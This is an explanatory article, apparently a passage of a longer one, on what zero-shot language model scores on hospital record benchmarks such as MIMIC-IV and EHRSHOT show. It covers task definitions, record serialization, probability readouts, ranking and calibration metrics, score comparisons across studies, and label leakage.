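# What zero-shot language model results on hospital record benchmarks can and cannot show about safe clinical use

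## What do these benchmarks ask a language model to do?

Hospitals keep an electronic health record (EHR) for each patient. For years, researchers have trained statistical models on these records to predict outcomes such as death, a long stay, a return to hospital, or an abnormal blood test. More recently, they have asked language models to make the same predictions without any training on the task. They turn the record into text, add a written question, and read off a probability. They score the answers on retrospective benchmarks, which are fixed sets of past records with known outcomes. A good score is evidence that a model could have predicted something about those past patients. Whether a hospital could safely use the model on future patients is a separate question, and most disputes about these results are about how much a good score helps answer it.

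### What is in the records

An electronic health record (EHR) is mostly a long list of timed, coded entries. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset whose entries cover lab measurements, bacterial cultures, doctors' orders, prescriptions, doses given, moves between wards and billing. For patients in the intensive care unit (ICU), the entries also cover infusions, fluid losses and bedside observations. Doctors' free-text notes are in a separate file that can be linked to the entries.

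Diagnoses mostly appear as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), in which I50.9, for example, means unspecified heart failure. Hospitals use these codes to bill, so a code reflects what the hospital charged for. Trained coders typically assign the codes from the signed notes after the patient has gone home.

Hospitals de-identify data before sharing it with outsiders. For MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues removed the identifiers that US privacy law lists, such as names, and replaced each patient number with a random one. They also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, so a four-hour gap between two blood tests is still four hours. But two patients admitted in "2130" may actually have been admitted a decade apart, and researchers can recover the true year only to within a three-year band. Everyone over 89 is given the age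 91. These changes have little effect on prediction tasks that depend on intervals, but they make it much harder to study how medicine changed from one year to the next.

Most of these benchmarks use one of two datasets, MIMIC-IV or EHRSHOT. MIMIC-IV covers patients who came through the emergency department or an ICU at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 2.2, which the evaluations discussed here use, has 299,712 patients and 431,231 admissions from 2008 to 2019; a 2024 release extended the data to 2022. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) contains the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients, with 41.6 million entries and no notes. It has far fewer patients than MIMIC-IV but about 95 times as many recorded encounters per patient, because it includes ordinary clinic visits and people who were never in an ICU.

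Access to both requires a data use agreement, which affects which models researchers test. For example, Shin and Kim (2026) ran every language model in *GLoC-EHR* on their own servers so that no patient data went to an outside company. In practice, this means using open-weight models, often small ones.

### The tasks

A task needs an outcome, a rule for what counts as positive, and a prediction time, which is when the prediction is supposed to happen. The model may use only information available by then. EHRSHOT's *Benchmark Tasks* page gives the following definitions.

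| Task | Prediction time | Counts as positive | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long stay | 11:59 pm, day of admission | Stay of at least 7 days | 25.3% |
| Readmission | 11:59 pm, day of admission | Return within 30 days of discharge | 13.0% |
| ICU transfer | 11:59 pm, day of admission | Move to the ICU during the visit | 4.5% |
| Thrombocytopenia | Just before the lab result | Platelets below 150 × 10⁹/L | 33.2% |
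| Hyperkalemia | Just before the lab result | Potassium above 5.5 mmol/L | 2.4% |
| Hypoglycemia | Just before the lab result | Glucose below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.5% |
| Hyponatremia | Just before the lab result | Sodium below 135 mmol/L | 28.5% |
| Anemia | Just before the lab result | Hemoglobin below 120 g/L | 69.0% |
| Six new diagnoses | 11:59 pm, day of discharge | First diagnosis within 365 days | Hypertension 13.7%, hyperlipidemia 12.7%, heart attack 6.8%, pancreatic cancer 3.8%, lupus 2.2%, celiac disease 1.3% |
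| Chest X-ray | 24 hours before the report | Any finding in the report | 65.5% |

Prevalence here means the share of labels, and one patient can supply many labels. For example, the 318,164 glucose labels come from 5,974 people. According to EHRSHOT's *Benchmark* page, the long-stay task excludes visits that end on the day they began, and the ICU task excludes transfers on the day of admission, which leaves out the patients whose need for intensive care was obvious from the start.

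Two entries in the table are doubtful. The project's documentation is inconsistent about when the model predicts readmission, giving the evening of admission in one place and the evening of discharge in another. These are different problems, since at discharge the model has the whole stay to read. The lab prevalences also depend on which count one uses. Of the same 184,880 hemoglobin results, the website lists 127,496 as anemia, while the tables of Wornow and colleagues add up to 24,625, or about 13%. The website attributes "slight" differences to changes made before public release, but these counts differ about fivefold, and some performance measures depend on prevalence.

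MIMIC-IV has no official tasks, so each team builds its own. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) defines six, including death in hospital and a stay of more than seven days, both predicted 24 hours after admission. Shin and Kim used the same release of the data and the same seven-day threshold, but 36.7% of their test admissions are long stays, compared with 21.5% of admissions in *MedJev*. One reason is that Shin and Kim kept only stays of at least 48 hours, a filter that nobody could apply to a real patient at hour 24. The 30-day readmission rates also differ, at 20.2% in *MedJev* and 6.9% in Shin and Kim. Two papers' scores for "readmission on MIMIC-IV" can therefore come from quite different tests.

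### One patient, from record to probability

An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, reaches the emergency department short of breath at 2:10 pm on 4 March 2143 (the year is in the future because the record's dates have been shifted). Nurses record a heart rate of 112 and an oxygen saturation of 90%. Her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is 1.4 mg/dL at 3:30 pm and 2.1 at 9 pm. A doctor admits her and orders furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. The next morning she moves to the ICU. She goes home on 13 March, and some days later a coder adds the ICD code for heart failure. She stayed nine days, so her label on the long-stay task is "yes".

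The researchers first cut the record at the prediction time, 11:59 pm on 4 March. They keep the vital signs, both creatinine values and the furosemide order, and remove the ICU transfer, the discharge and the heart failure code. This step is easy to get wrong because the time attached to an entry may differ from when staff could have seen it. Lee and colleagues removed diagnoses stamped at discharge from their 24-hour tasks for this reason. They also discarded everything more than 365 days old.

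Next comes serialization, which turns the coded entries into text. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, write one entry per line, replace each code with its description, and keep only the most recent occurrence of each. In that format part of the woman's record would look like this:

```
Creatinine in serum (mg/dL): 2.1
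furosemide injection
Oxygen saturation (%): 90
Heart rate: 112
Emergency visit
FEMALE
```

The earlier creatinine value is missing, so the model gets only one abnormal creatinine value, whereas a doctor looking at the chart would see kidney function getting worse within six hours. Lee and colleagues instead write the record as JSON, a format of named fields, with sections for demographics, history, lab measurements and drugs.

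Hegselmann and colleagues compared several record formats on EHRSHOT using AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.769 when they kept the latest occurrence of each code and 0.721 when they kept the first. Adding dates and times did not help, and JSON, XML, YAML and Markdown all scored between 0.759 and 0.764, so the choice of content mattered more than the syntax. However, they used a trained classifier on top of the language model, and a model that answers a written question directly might be more sensitive to format.

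The length of a patient's record also limits how much of it a model can be given. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shin and Kim found that the first 24 hours of a MIMIC-IV admission take 4,700 tokens on average when every event is written out, and that a tenth of cases need 14,000 or more. A full admission averages 12,800 tokens. Their zero-shot prompts remove duplicates and include the newest entries first, up to 8,192 tokens, so they may leave out the older history of the sickest and longest-treated patients.

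Finally, the researchers add the question, such as whether the patient will stay in hospital for at least seven days, and an instruction on how to answer. Shin and Kim's instruction is "Answer 1 if yes, 0 if no".

### Three ways to read out a probability

A language model produces text, and a benchmark needs a number. The commonest solution uses the scores that the model computes for every possible next token before it writes anything. Researchers take the score ℓ for "yes" and the score for "no" and convert the pair into a probability:

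p(yes) = exp(ℓ_yes / T) / [exp(ℓ_yes / T) + exp(ℓ_no / T)]

The temperature T sharpens or softens the result. If the woman's scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 3.0 for "no", her probability of a long stay is 0.27 with T = 1. Lee and colleagues set T to 1.07 and then apply a second, similar softening, which would raise her probability to about 0.30. The formula ignores every other token the model could have produced. Hegselmann and colleagues ignore fewer of them by adding up variants of each answer, such as different capitalizations.

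A second approach is to have the model state a number. One prompt in *CLSGen* (2026) has the model reason briefly about a clinical document, then give a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the patient will die outside hospital within a given number of days. A template in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) instead has the model give its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. With that wording, a reply of "no, 0.8" means a 20% risk, and an analyst who forgets to subtract the probability from 1 when the guess is "no" will get meaningless results. Stated numbers work with any chat model, including one whose internal scores are hidden.

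The remaining option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten answers per patient in one of its experiments. Ten answers allow only eleven possible scores, so many patients tie. This is a problem for rare outcomes, because a patient with a 3% risk and one with a 0.3% risk will both usually get zero out of ten.

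The three numbers may not agree, and the token probability can stop giving a graded estimate of risk if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Jang and colleagues tested this on 3,228 patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, with death in hospital as the outcome. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered at once, its confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1. When it reasoned first, its lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998, which left almost no graded risk to rank patients by. In 71.7% of cases the written reasoning ended with an explicit verdict just before the answer, so the final token mostly repeated that verdict. A benchmark score therefore reflects the serialization, prompt and readout as well as the model.

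### What "zero-shot" covers

Strictly, zero-shot prompting means giving the model the record and a question, with no labelled examples of the task. The literature also includes several similar set-ups, and it is easy to confuse their scores.

EHRSHOT is designed for few-shot evaluation. For each task, Wornow and colleagues supply small fixed training samples, and the researcher fits a model on, say, eight positive and eight negative patients before testing it. They also favoured patients with rare outcomes when choosing the cohort, so that there would be enough positives to train on. Someone running a zero-shot test skips the training samples but uses the same test patients, among whom these outcomes are more common than in an unselected group. Few-shot testing can also mean putting a few solved cases in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

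Another set-up uses the language model only to encode the record. Hegselmann and colleagues feed the serialized record to a model that returns an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers summarizing the text. They then train a logistic regression on those numbers with labelled patients, which makes this supervised learning. Scores can differ widely from those obtained by prompting. The 0.769 above comes from embeddings plus a classifier trained on all available labels, while a sibling model of the same size that answered yes or no, on shorter inputs, reached 0.611. The paper's title is accurate about encoders but would mislead a reader who took it as a claim about prompting.

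Some generative models are trained on records from the start. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, trained a model called RAVEN on patient histories from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, to predict everything that would appear at a patient's next visit. The full dataset covers about 1.29 million people. Related models forecast a disease by simulating many possible futures for a patient and counting how often the disease appears. Gao and colleagues call RAVEN's disease forecasts zero-shot because nobody fine-tuned it for a particular disease. This is a legitimate use of the term, but RAVEN had learned from about 900,000 patients of the hospital system that supplied its main test data. The study also prompted MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, with records written out as text.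 Both results are called zero-shot, but only the MedGemma result bears on what a language model can do with an unfamiliar hospital's records.

Even prompted models can be hard to classify as zero-shot. Lee and colleagues evaluate MedJev without giving it labels for the six tasks, but they had already adapted it on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the source of its test patients. From here on, "zero-shot" means prompting without labelled examples of the task, and any other exposure to the hospital's data is a separate fact about the model.

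### Scoring ten patients

Suppose a model has given ten patients the following probabilities of a long stay, and two of them did stay long.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Long stay | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

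AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Two patients with the outcome and eight without it make 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Patient A scores higher than all eight short-stay patients, and patient C scores higher than all of them except B. The patient with the outcome therefore has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

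AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranked list, note the precision at each true case, and average these values. Precision is 1 of 1 at A and 2 of 3 at C, so the average is 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.2, the prevalence. Replacing each short stayer with ten identical copies makes the outcome rare. The AUROC is still 0.94, because the same pairs are repeated. But ten copies of B now rank above C, so precision at C drops to 2 in 12 and the AUPRC falls to 0.58. The model ranks patients as well as before, but a much larger share of those it flags are false alarms. The two counts of anemia in EHRSHOT matter for the same reason, since random guessing would give an AUPRC of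 0.69 on one and 0.13 on the other.

Neither measure captures calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients who get a prediction of 30% will have the outcome. In the example, the average prediction is 0.46 but only 20% of the patients stayed long, so the model badly overstates the risk even though it ranks patients well. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch by grouping the predictions into bins by predicted probability. It is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of patients in the bin. With two bins split at 0.5, patients A to E have an average prediction of 0.70 and an observed frequency of 0.40, a gap of 0.30. Patients F to J have an average prediction of 0.22 and an observed frequency of zero, a gap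 of 0.22. Each bin holds half the patients, so the ECE is 0.26.

Halving every prediction keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC and AUPRC don't change, but the ECE drops to 0.03. Part of that drop occurs only because all ten predictions now fall into the lower bin, where errors in opposite directions cancel. With the original two groups of five, the ECE would be 0.08. Because ECE depends on the bins, ECE figures from papers that bin differently are only roughly comparable.

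Good ranking with bad probabilities does occur in practice. On death in hospital, MedJev reached an AUROC of 0.926, but its average predicted risk was 31%, while 2.6% of the patients died. This mismatch would not have been visible from the results reported in many papers. *CURA* (2026), a study of risk prediction from clinical text, notes that the great majority of such work optimizes and reports ranking measures, with little attention to calibration.

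### Four claims a score might support

People cite benchmark scores in support of at least four different claims, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest claim is that the model ranks patients, so that those who go on to have the outcome tend to get higher scores. AUROC on a clean test measures this ranking for the patients in the test and the outcome as the dataset defines it. It doesn't measure how well that definition matches what a doctor cares about.

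A stronger claim is that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that a ward could plan on the outcome occurring in three of every ten patients given a 30% risk. This requires the model to be well calibrated at the hospital that will use it, because a model can be right on average in one population and far off in another where the outcome is rarer.

Whether acting on the predictions helps patients depends on things no benchmark record contains. Someone has to choose a threshold, staff have to act differently when a prediction exceeds it, and that action has to work. If a hospital has no spare discharge planners, even a perfect forecast of the woman's nine-day stay won't help her. The problem is clearest with lab tests, because a forecast made just before the result arrives has to be useful in the few moments before then or justify skipping the test.

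The last claim is that deployment is safe. It covers everything involved in using the model, including the staff who read the output, the patients for whom the model is wrong, and what happens when the record system or the patient population changes. A model could rank patients well, give well-calibrated probabilities and help the average patient, and still be unsafe. For instance, it could consistently miss one kind of patient while staff monitor patients less closely because the software is running.

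## How well do zero-shot models predict?

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the published results on this mostly agree. Prompted language models usually rank patients well for risk of death in hospital, less well for a long stay, and only weakly for readmission. A conventional model trained on tens of thousands of labelled records from the same hospital beats them on nearly every task. When a zero-shot model matches a conventional one, the conventional model usually had few labelled records to train on.

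### Scores on MIMIC-IV

This pattern goes back at least to 2024, when *ClinicalBench*, a study by Canyu Chen and colleagues, compared language models with traditional machine learning on predicting death, length of stay and readmission. According to Shin and Kim, the language models did not outperform the traditional ones. In October 2026, Shin and Kim reused that study's instruction with two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion). Their supervised baseline was LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. They trained it on how often each code appeared in about 25,000 admissions.

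Also in October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested MedJev, a 9-billion-parameter model that answers in a single pass, without writing anything first. They also tested Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose model MedJev is derived from, and trained XGBoost, another gradient-boosted tree program. In November, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, prompted Mistral-7B as a baseline for their own trained system.

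| Study | Model | Labelled admissions | Death in hospital | Long stay | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shin and Kim | Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.814 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | None | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.527 |
| | LightGBM | About 25,000 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 0.776 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | None | 0.899 | 0.664 | 0.650 |
| | MedJev | None | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.671 |
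| | XGBoost | At most 1,000 | 0.902 | 0.719 | 0.684 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mistral-7B | None | 0.627 | – | 0.528 |
| | XGBoost | 279,000 or more | 0.868 | – | 0.742 |

All figures are AUROCs. Rows from the same study use the same test patients, so comparing them is much more reliable than comparing rows across studies. Shin and Kim's study and Lee and colleagues' study both predict death and long stay 24 hours after admission, but they select patients differently. Gupta and colleagues predict death at admission, when the record holds much less about the current illness. That is probably why their XGBoost model scores below Shin and Kim's LightGBM model, despite training on over ten times as many admissions. All three studies make their readmission predictions at the end of the stay.

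AUROC also overstates how well the zero-shot models predict rare outcomes. For death, Llama's AUPRC was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for guessing and 0.45 for LightGBM. For readmission, Llama's AUPRC was 0.073, compared with 0.069 for guessing.

Gupta and colleagues show what such a gap means on a ward. They chose an alarm threshold for each model on separate validation patients, then applied it to 34,828 test admissions, of which 988 ended in death. Mistral flagged 38% of the patients who died, but only about 5% of all the patients it flagged died, so it raised roughly 7,600 alarms. XGBoost flagged 29% of the patients who died, and 34% of all the patients it flagged died, so it raised about 850 alarms.

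The record text did contain the information that Mistral missed. Gupta and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the unchanged base model's internal representation of the record, and it predicted death with an AUROC of 0.848. When they adapted the model itself to the hospital's records and the task, the AUROC reached 0.932, the best result in their study. Mistral's poor zero-shot score therefore reflects the prompting more than a lack of information in the record. The model's internal representation separated high-risk from low-risk patients fairly well, but a yes-or-no question mostly failed to elicit that distinction.

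Larger open models can do much better than Mistral without training on the task. *EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu et al., 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.903 for predicting death in hospital and averaged 0.825 over 18 risk-prediction tasks from MIMIC-IV. The paper's own model, EHR-R1-72B, scored 0.979 and 0.952 respectively, but its training set included millions of worked cases from MIMIC-IV covering the same kinds of task, so it counts as a supervised model on this dataset.

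### Why MedJev could match a trained model

MedJev's score for death is the most impressive zero-shot result in the table, but Lee and colleagues trained their supervised baselines on at most 1,000 of the 265,273 admissions available for training. About 2.2% of admissions in their data end in death, so XGBoost had around 22 deaths to learn from. A tree model can learn little beyond the strongest warning signs from so few deaths, whereas a language model has already learned from medical text that high lactate and low blood pressure are dangerous.

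The comparison supports the claim that MedJev ranks patients by risk of death about as well as trees trained on 1,000 admissions, but it doesn't show that MedJev matches a model the hospital could train on all its data. Shin and Kim's LightGBM had about 790 deaths in its training data and scored 0.953. This suggests that a fully trained baseline would outperform MedJev, but the results aren't directly comparable because Shin and Kim excluded stays shorter than 48 hours and used different inputs. A direct test would train XGBoost on all 265,273 admissions and score it on MedJev's test patients.

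MedJev's lead is uncertain even against the small baseline. XGBoost scored 0.023 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.054 lower to 0.006 higher. The two were also too close on readmission to tell which was better.

MedJev's adaptation on MIMIC-IV notes can account for only a small part of the result, because Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.899 without it.

### Scores on EHRSHOT

EHRSHOT is a useful second test because it comes from another hospital and covers more kinds of question. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, tested Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT5-Mini on all 15 of EHRSHOT's yes-or-no tasks. They gave the models up to 8,192 tokens of each record and had them reason in writing. They then sampled ten answers and used the share of "yes" as the score.

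Averaged over the 15 tasks, Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.610 and GPT5-Mini 0.644. GPT5-Mini averaged 0.680 on the three operational tasks (long stay, readmission and ICU transfer) and 0.613 on the six new diagnoses. Its average on the other six tasks (five lab tasks and the chest X-ray) works out to about 0.66. The table compares zero-shot results on six of the 15 tasks with those of two supervised models that used all the training labels. One is a tree model that uses counts of codes. The other is CLMBR-T, which was first trained to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million patients from the same hospital system.

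| Task | Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | GPT5-Mini, zero-shot | Trees on code counts | CLMBR-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long stay | 0.650 | 0.742 | 0.709 | 0.818 |
| Readmission | 0.561 | 0.609 | 0.785 | 0.791 |
| ICU transfer | 0.707 | 0.688 | 0.726 | 0.845 |
| New hypertension | 0.552 | 0.646 | 0.693 | 0.721 |
| New hyperlipidemia | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.702 | 0.689 |
| New celiac disease | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.671 | 0.543 |

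Zero-shot prediction succeeded on long stays. GPT5-Mini, with no labels, scored higher than trees trained on 2,569 labelled cases, though well below CLMBR-T. It also did fairly well on first heart attacks, scoring 0.739. It was far behind both trained models on readmission, and neither language model ranked patients at all on celiac disease.

Liao and colleagues report that EHR-R1-72B's zero-shot AUROC on 14 of these tasks was 10% higher than that of the baseline models. EHR-R1 had no labels from EHRSHOT, but its training included labelled cases of long stay, readmission and ICU transfer from MIMIC-IV. Its advantage is therefore evidence that such training carries over to another hospital, but does not show how well a general-purpose model predicts when prompted.

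### How precise are the scores?

An AUROC comes from a finite set of patients, and a different set would have given a different number. Celiac disease shows how large this effect can be. EHRSHOT's test split has 2,222 labels for it, and only 21 are positive. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. For an AUROC of A, with m positive and n negative cases, it is:

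SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁, which equals A / (2 − A), is the estimated chance that two random positive cases both score higher than one random negative case. Q₂, which equals 2A² / (1 + A), is the estimated chance that one random positive case scores higher than both of two random negative cases.

The tree model's AUROC for celiac disease was 0.671, with m = 21 and n = 2,201. Q₁ is therefore 0.505 and Q₂ is 0.539, and the three terms in the square brackets are 0.22, 1.09 and 195.0. Dividing their sum by 46,221 gives 0.00425, so the standard error is 0.065. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.54 to 0.80, so the model could be nearly useless or quite good.

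Almost all the uncertainty comes from the third term, which after the division is close to (Q₂ − A²) / m. Precision therefore depends mostly on the number of positive cases, which is 21 here, and adding thousands more patients without celiac disease would barely narrow the interval. Halving its width would take about 84 positive cases.

Demirel and colleagues estimated their intervals by bootstrapping. They drew many new test sets at random from the original one and recomputed the score each time. For the same tree model, this gave an interval of 0.51 to 0.83, slightly wider than the one from the formula. Both methods treat each label as independent, so if several of the 21 positives came from the same person, the true uncertainty would be larger.

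The two zero-shot scores for celiac disease look far more precise, with an interval of only 0.495 to 0.498 for Qwen3-8B. This apparent precision comes from scoring each patient by ten sampled answers, which leaves almost every patient tied at zero when the disease is this rare. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so the score would be exactly 0.5 if everyone tied. The reported 0.497 would result if all 21 patients with the disease scored zero and about 13 of the 2,201 others got at least one "yes". The narrow interval shows that the model reliably failed to separate the patients under this scoring method. Scoring by token probabilities might have found some ranking among them.

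Shin and Kim report no intervals for their zero-shot models, but the formula gives approximate ones. For death, with about 214 deaths among 6,804 test admissions, Llama's score of 0.827 has an interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.86. Llama therefore ranked patients clearly better than chance, but clearly worse than LightGBM did. For readmission, with about 521 positives, the interval around Llama's 0.527 runs from 0.50 to 0.55, so it may have done hardly better than guessing.

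The same check suggests that Lee and colleagues scored MedJev on a much smaller sample than the 33,234 test admissions they list for the mortality task. At a 2.2% death rate, those admissions would include about 730 deaths, enough to put the interval within about 0.013 of the score on either side. The reported interval, 0.881 to 0.960, is about three times as wide, and the death rate among the scored patients is 2.6%. The scored sample probably included fewer than a hundred deaths. MedJev still ranks patients by risk of death far better than chance, but the difference between its score of 0.926 and, say, 0.90 means little.

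### Severity is easier than hospital operations

In all three MIMIC-IV studies, zero-shot models score best on death and worst on readmission. Trained models also do worse on readmission, so this pattern alone is little evidence about language models. The gap between zero-shot and trained models is more informative. In Shin and Kim's results, Llama trails LightGBM by 0.13 on death, 0.22 on long stay and 0.25 on readmission.

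Lee and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Death depends heavily on how ill the patient is, and the signs of severe illness are much the same everywhere and appear throughout medical writing. Admission and discharge also depend on local policy, staffing and the supply of beds. A model trained on the hospital's own records can learn some of these local patterns, but a prompted model has no such training. Their emergency department results fit this account. In predicting at triage whether a patient would be admitted, MedJev scored 0.745 and XGBoost 0.809, even though XGBoost again had at most 1,000 labels. Two hours after arrival, the scores were 0.742 and 0.824.

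Other results fit this pattern less well. GPT5-Mini beat the count-based trees on long stay at Stanford, even though long stay is clearly an operational outcome. Mistral trailed XGBoost by slightly more on death than on readmission. The pattern is reasonable to expect from a capable model, but it has exceptions in both directions.

How the record is presented to the model may matter as much as which outcome is predicted. Lee and colleagues' prompt includes the number of admissions in the past year, a well-known warning sign for readmission. Shin and Kim's prompt removes repeated entries, which hides much of that history. It also describes lab results in words, such as "high, above the reference range", whereas Lee and colleagues give the numbers. Either difference could help explain why MedJev reached 0.671 on readmission and Llama only 0.527, but nobody has run both prompts on the same model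 and patients.

### Why written reasoning lowered the scores

Shin and Kim found that models predicted worse when they reasoned in writing before answering. Llama's AUROC fell from 0.827 to 0.678 for death and from 0.639 to 0.519 for long stay, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 0.814 to 0.549 for death. A second prompt, which had the models list evidence from the record and then answer, gave lower scores again, although 94% of the findings Llama listed were in the record.

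Part of the drop probably comes from the same loss of graded token probabilities that Jang and colleagues saw when gpt-oss-120b reasoned first. Graded probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.94 for the ten patients scored in the previous section. If the model instead outputs only "yes" for patients A to E and "no" for the rest, each of the two long stayers ties with three short stayers and beats five. The AUROC is then (5 + 1.5) / 8, or 0.81, which is 0.13 lower even though the model's underlying estimate for each patient is the same.

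The results from Shin and Kim's own trained model fit this explanation. At an intermediate stage, after the model had learned to imitate written rationales, 99.8% of its answers had a probability below 0.02 or above 0.98, and its average AUROC over the three tasks was 0.658. After reinforcement learning, 31% of its answers were that extreme and its average AUROC was 0.866. But reinforcement learning changed more than the spread of the probabilities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spread.

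Averaging over several sampled answers restores some gradation, which may be why GPT5-Mini still reached 0.742 on long stay when it reasoned in writing. Shin and Kim showed that a token probability taken after a single chain of reasoning ranks patients poorly, at least with these two models. Their result does not show that reasoning makes a model's clinical judgement worse.

### How much the model matters

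Model size does not predict these scores well. Llama has about forty times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, yet its average AUROC across Shin and Kim's three tasks was only 0.018 higher. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.421 on long stay, which means it tended to assign higher risks to patients who went home sooner. Pythia-2.8B, an older model with no training in following instructions, scored 0.629 on the same patients. Rankings also vary by task. MedJev scored higher than Qwen3.5-9B on death and long stay, but lower on admission two hours after arrival.

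This instability makes it risky to say that "language models" can or can't predict an outcome, and it limits how long the results will stay current. None of these studies tested a leading commercial model of late 2026, and the newest commercial model scored here, GPT5-Mini, is a small version of a 2025 system. Better models may well score higher. Data agreements make testing them harder but not impossible, since Demirel and colleagues ran GPT5-Mini on Stanford's records through a cloud service that complies with US health-privacy law. Their methods that call the model once per patient cost about $50 per task.

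### The case for zero-shot prediction when labels are scarce

The best argument for zero-shot prediction is that it needs no training labels. A small hospital may have too few cases to train a model, and a new disease has no past cases. Users can also prompt the model with a new question as soon as they think of it.

Lee and colleagues found that the number of labels a conventional model needs to match MedJev's zero-shot predictions depends on the outcome. XGBoost needed about 100 labels to match it when predicting admission two hours after arrival, and about 200 when predicting admission at triage. For long stay, a logistic regression on weighted word counts needed about 200. Readmission took about 1,000, and no baseline matched MedJev for death with up to 1,000 labels.

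Demirel and colleagues found something similar on EHRSHOT. With ten positive and ten negative training cases per task, the count-based trees averaged 0.594 and CLMBR-T 0.597, both below GPT5-Mini's zero-shot 0.644. The two trained models also used up to 100 more labelled cases to tune their settings, which makes the zero-shot result more impressive. But results varied widely by task. GPT5-Mini beat every method given twenty training cases at predicting long stays, but at predicting readmission it scored 0.609, far below the trees' 0.712 and CLMBR-T's 0.771 with the same number of cases.

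Many of these tasks have plenty of labels because hospitals routinely record how long patients stay, whether they die and whether they return to the same hospital. MIMIC-IV has hundreds of thousands of such labels, and a hospital with a few years of digital records will have thousands. Zero-shot prediction has little to offer for these tasks unless it can match a model trained on all the available labels, and so far it usually can't.

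The evidence for zero-shot prediction is weakest for rare diseases, where labels are scarce. GPT5-Mini failed on celiac disease, and its scores for the other diagnoses imply an average of only about 0.58 for lupus and pancreatic cancer. Zero-shot models are flexible but not always accurate. When Shin and Kim used Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether a patient's next lab result would be low, it scored 0.556 for sodium and 0.525 for platelets.

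When a hospital has a few labels, using the language model to summarize records for a classifier may work better than asking it for predictions directly. Demirel and colleagues had GPT5-Mini write a short summary of each patient's risk factors, protective factors and missing information, then trained a simple classifier on a numerical encoding of the summaries. With twenty training cases per task, the classifier averaged 0.701, compared with 0.644 for the zero-shot answers and 0.609 for the same kind of classifier using the unsummarized records. With all the labels, it reached 0.772, compared with 0.725 for CLMBR-T.

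A hospital that uses a zero-shot model doesn't need labels for training, but it still needs them to test whether the model works on its own patients. If only 21 of those patients have the disease, the test result will have an interval of roughly 0.13 either way, just as it would for a trained model. Hospitals with too few cases to train a model will therefore often have too few to test a zero-shot model adequately.

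## Could the model have seen the answer?

A model can get the answer to a test question without predicting it, through either leakage or contamination. Leakage means the record in the prompt contains something nobody could have known at prediction time, such as a diagnosis that a coder added after the patient died. Contamination means the model's training data included the test records or text derived from them. Leakage helps any model that uses the record, even a simple regression, and readers can often find it by working out when each input became available. Contamination is harder to check because the developers of most large models do not publish their training data. Leakage is well documented in research on hospital records, and one of the highest zero-shot scores in the literature depends on it. It is still unknown whether contamination has raised any of the scores in the previous section.

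### Diagnosis codes from after the discharge

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* how much a model can gain from one leaking input. They took 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 ended in death, and trained models to predict those deaths from the admission's ICD codes alone. On held-out patients, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. These scores were higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record.

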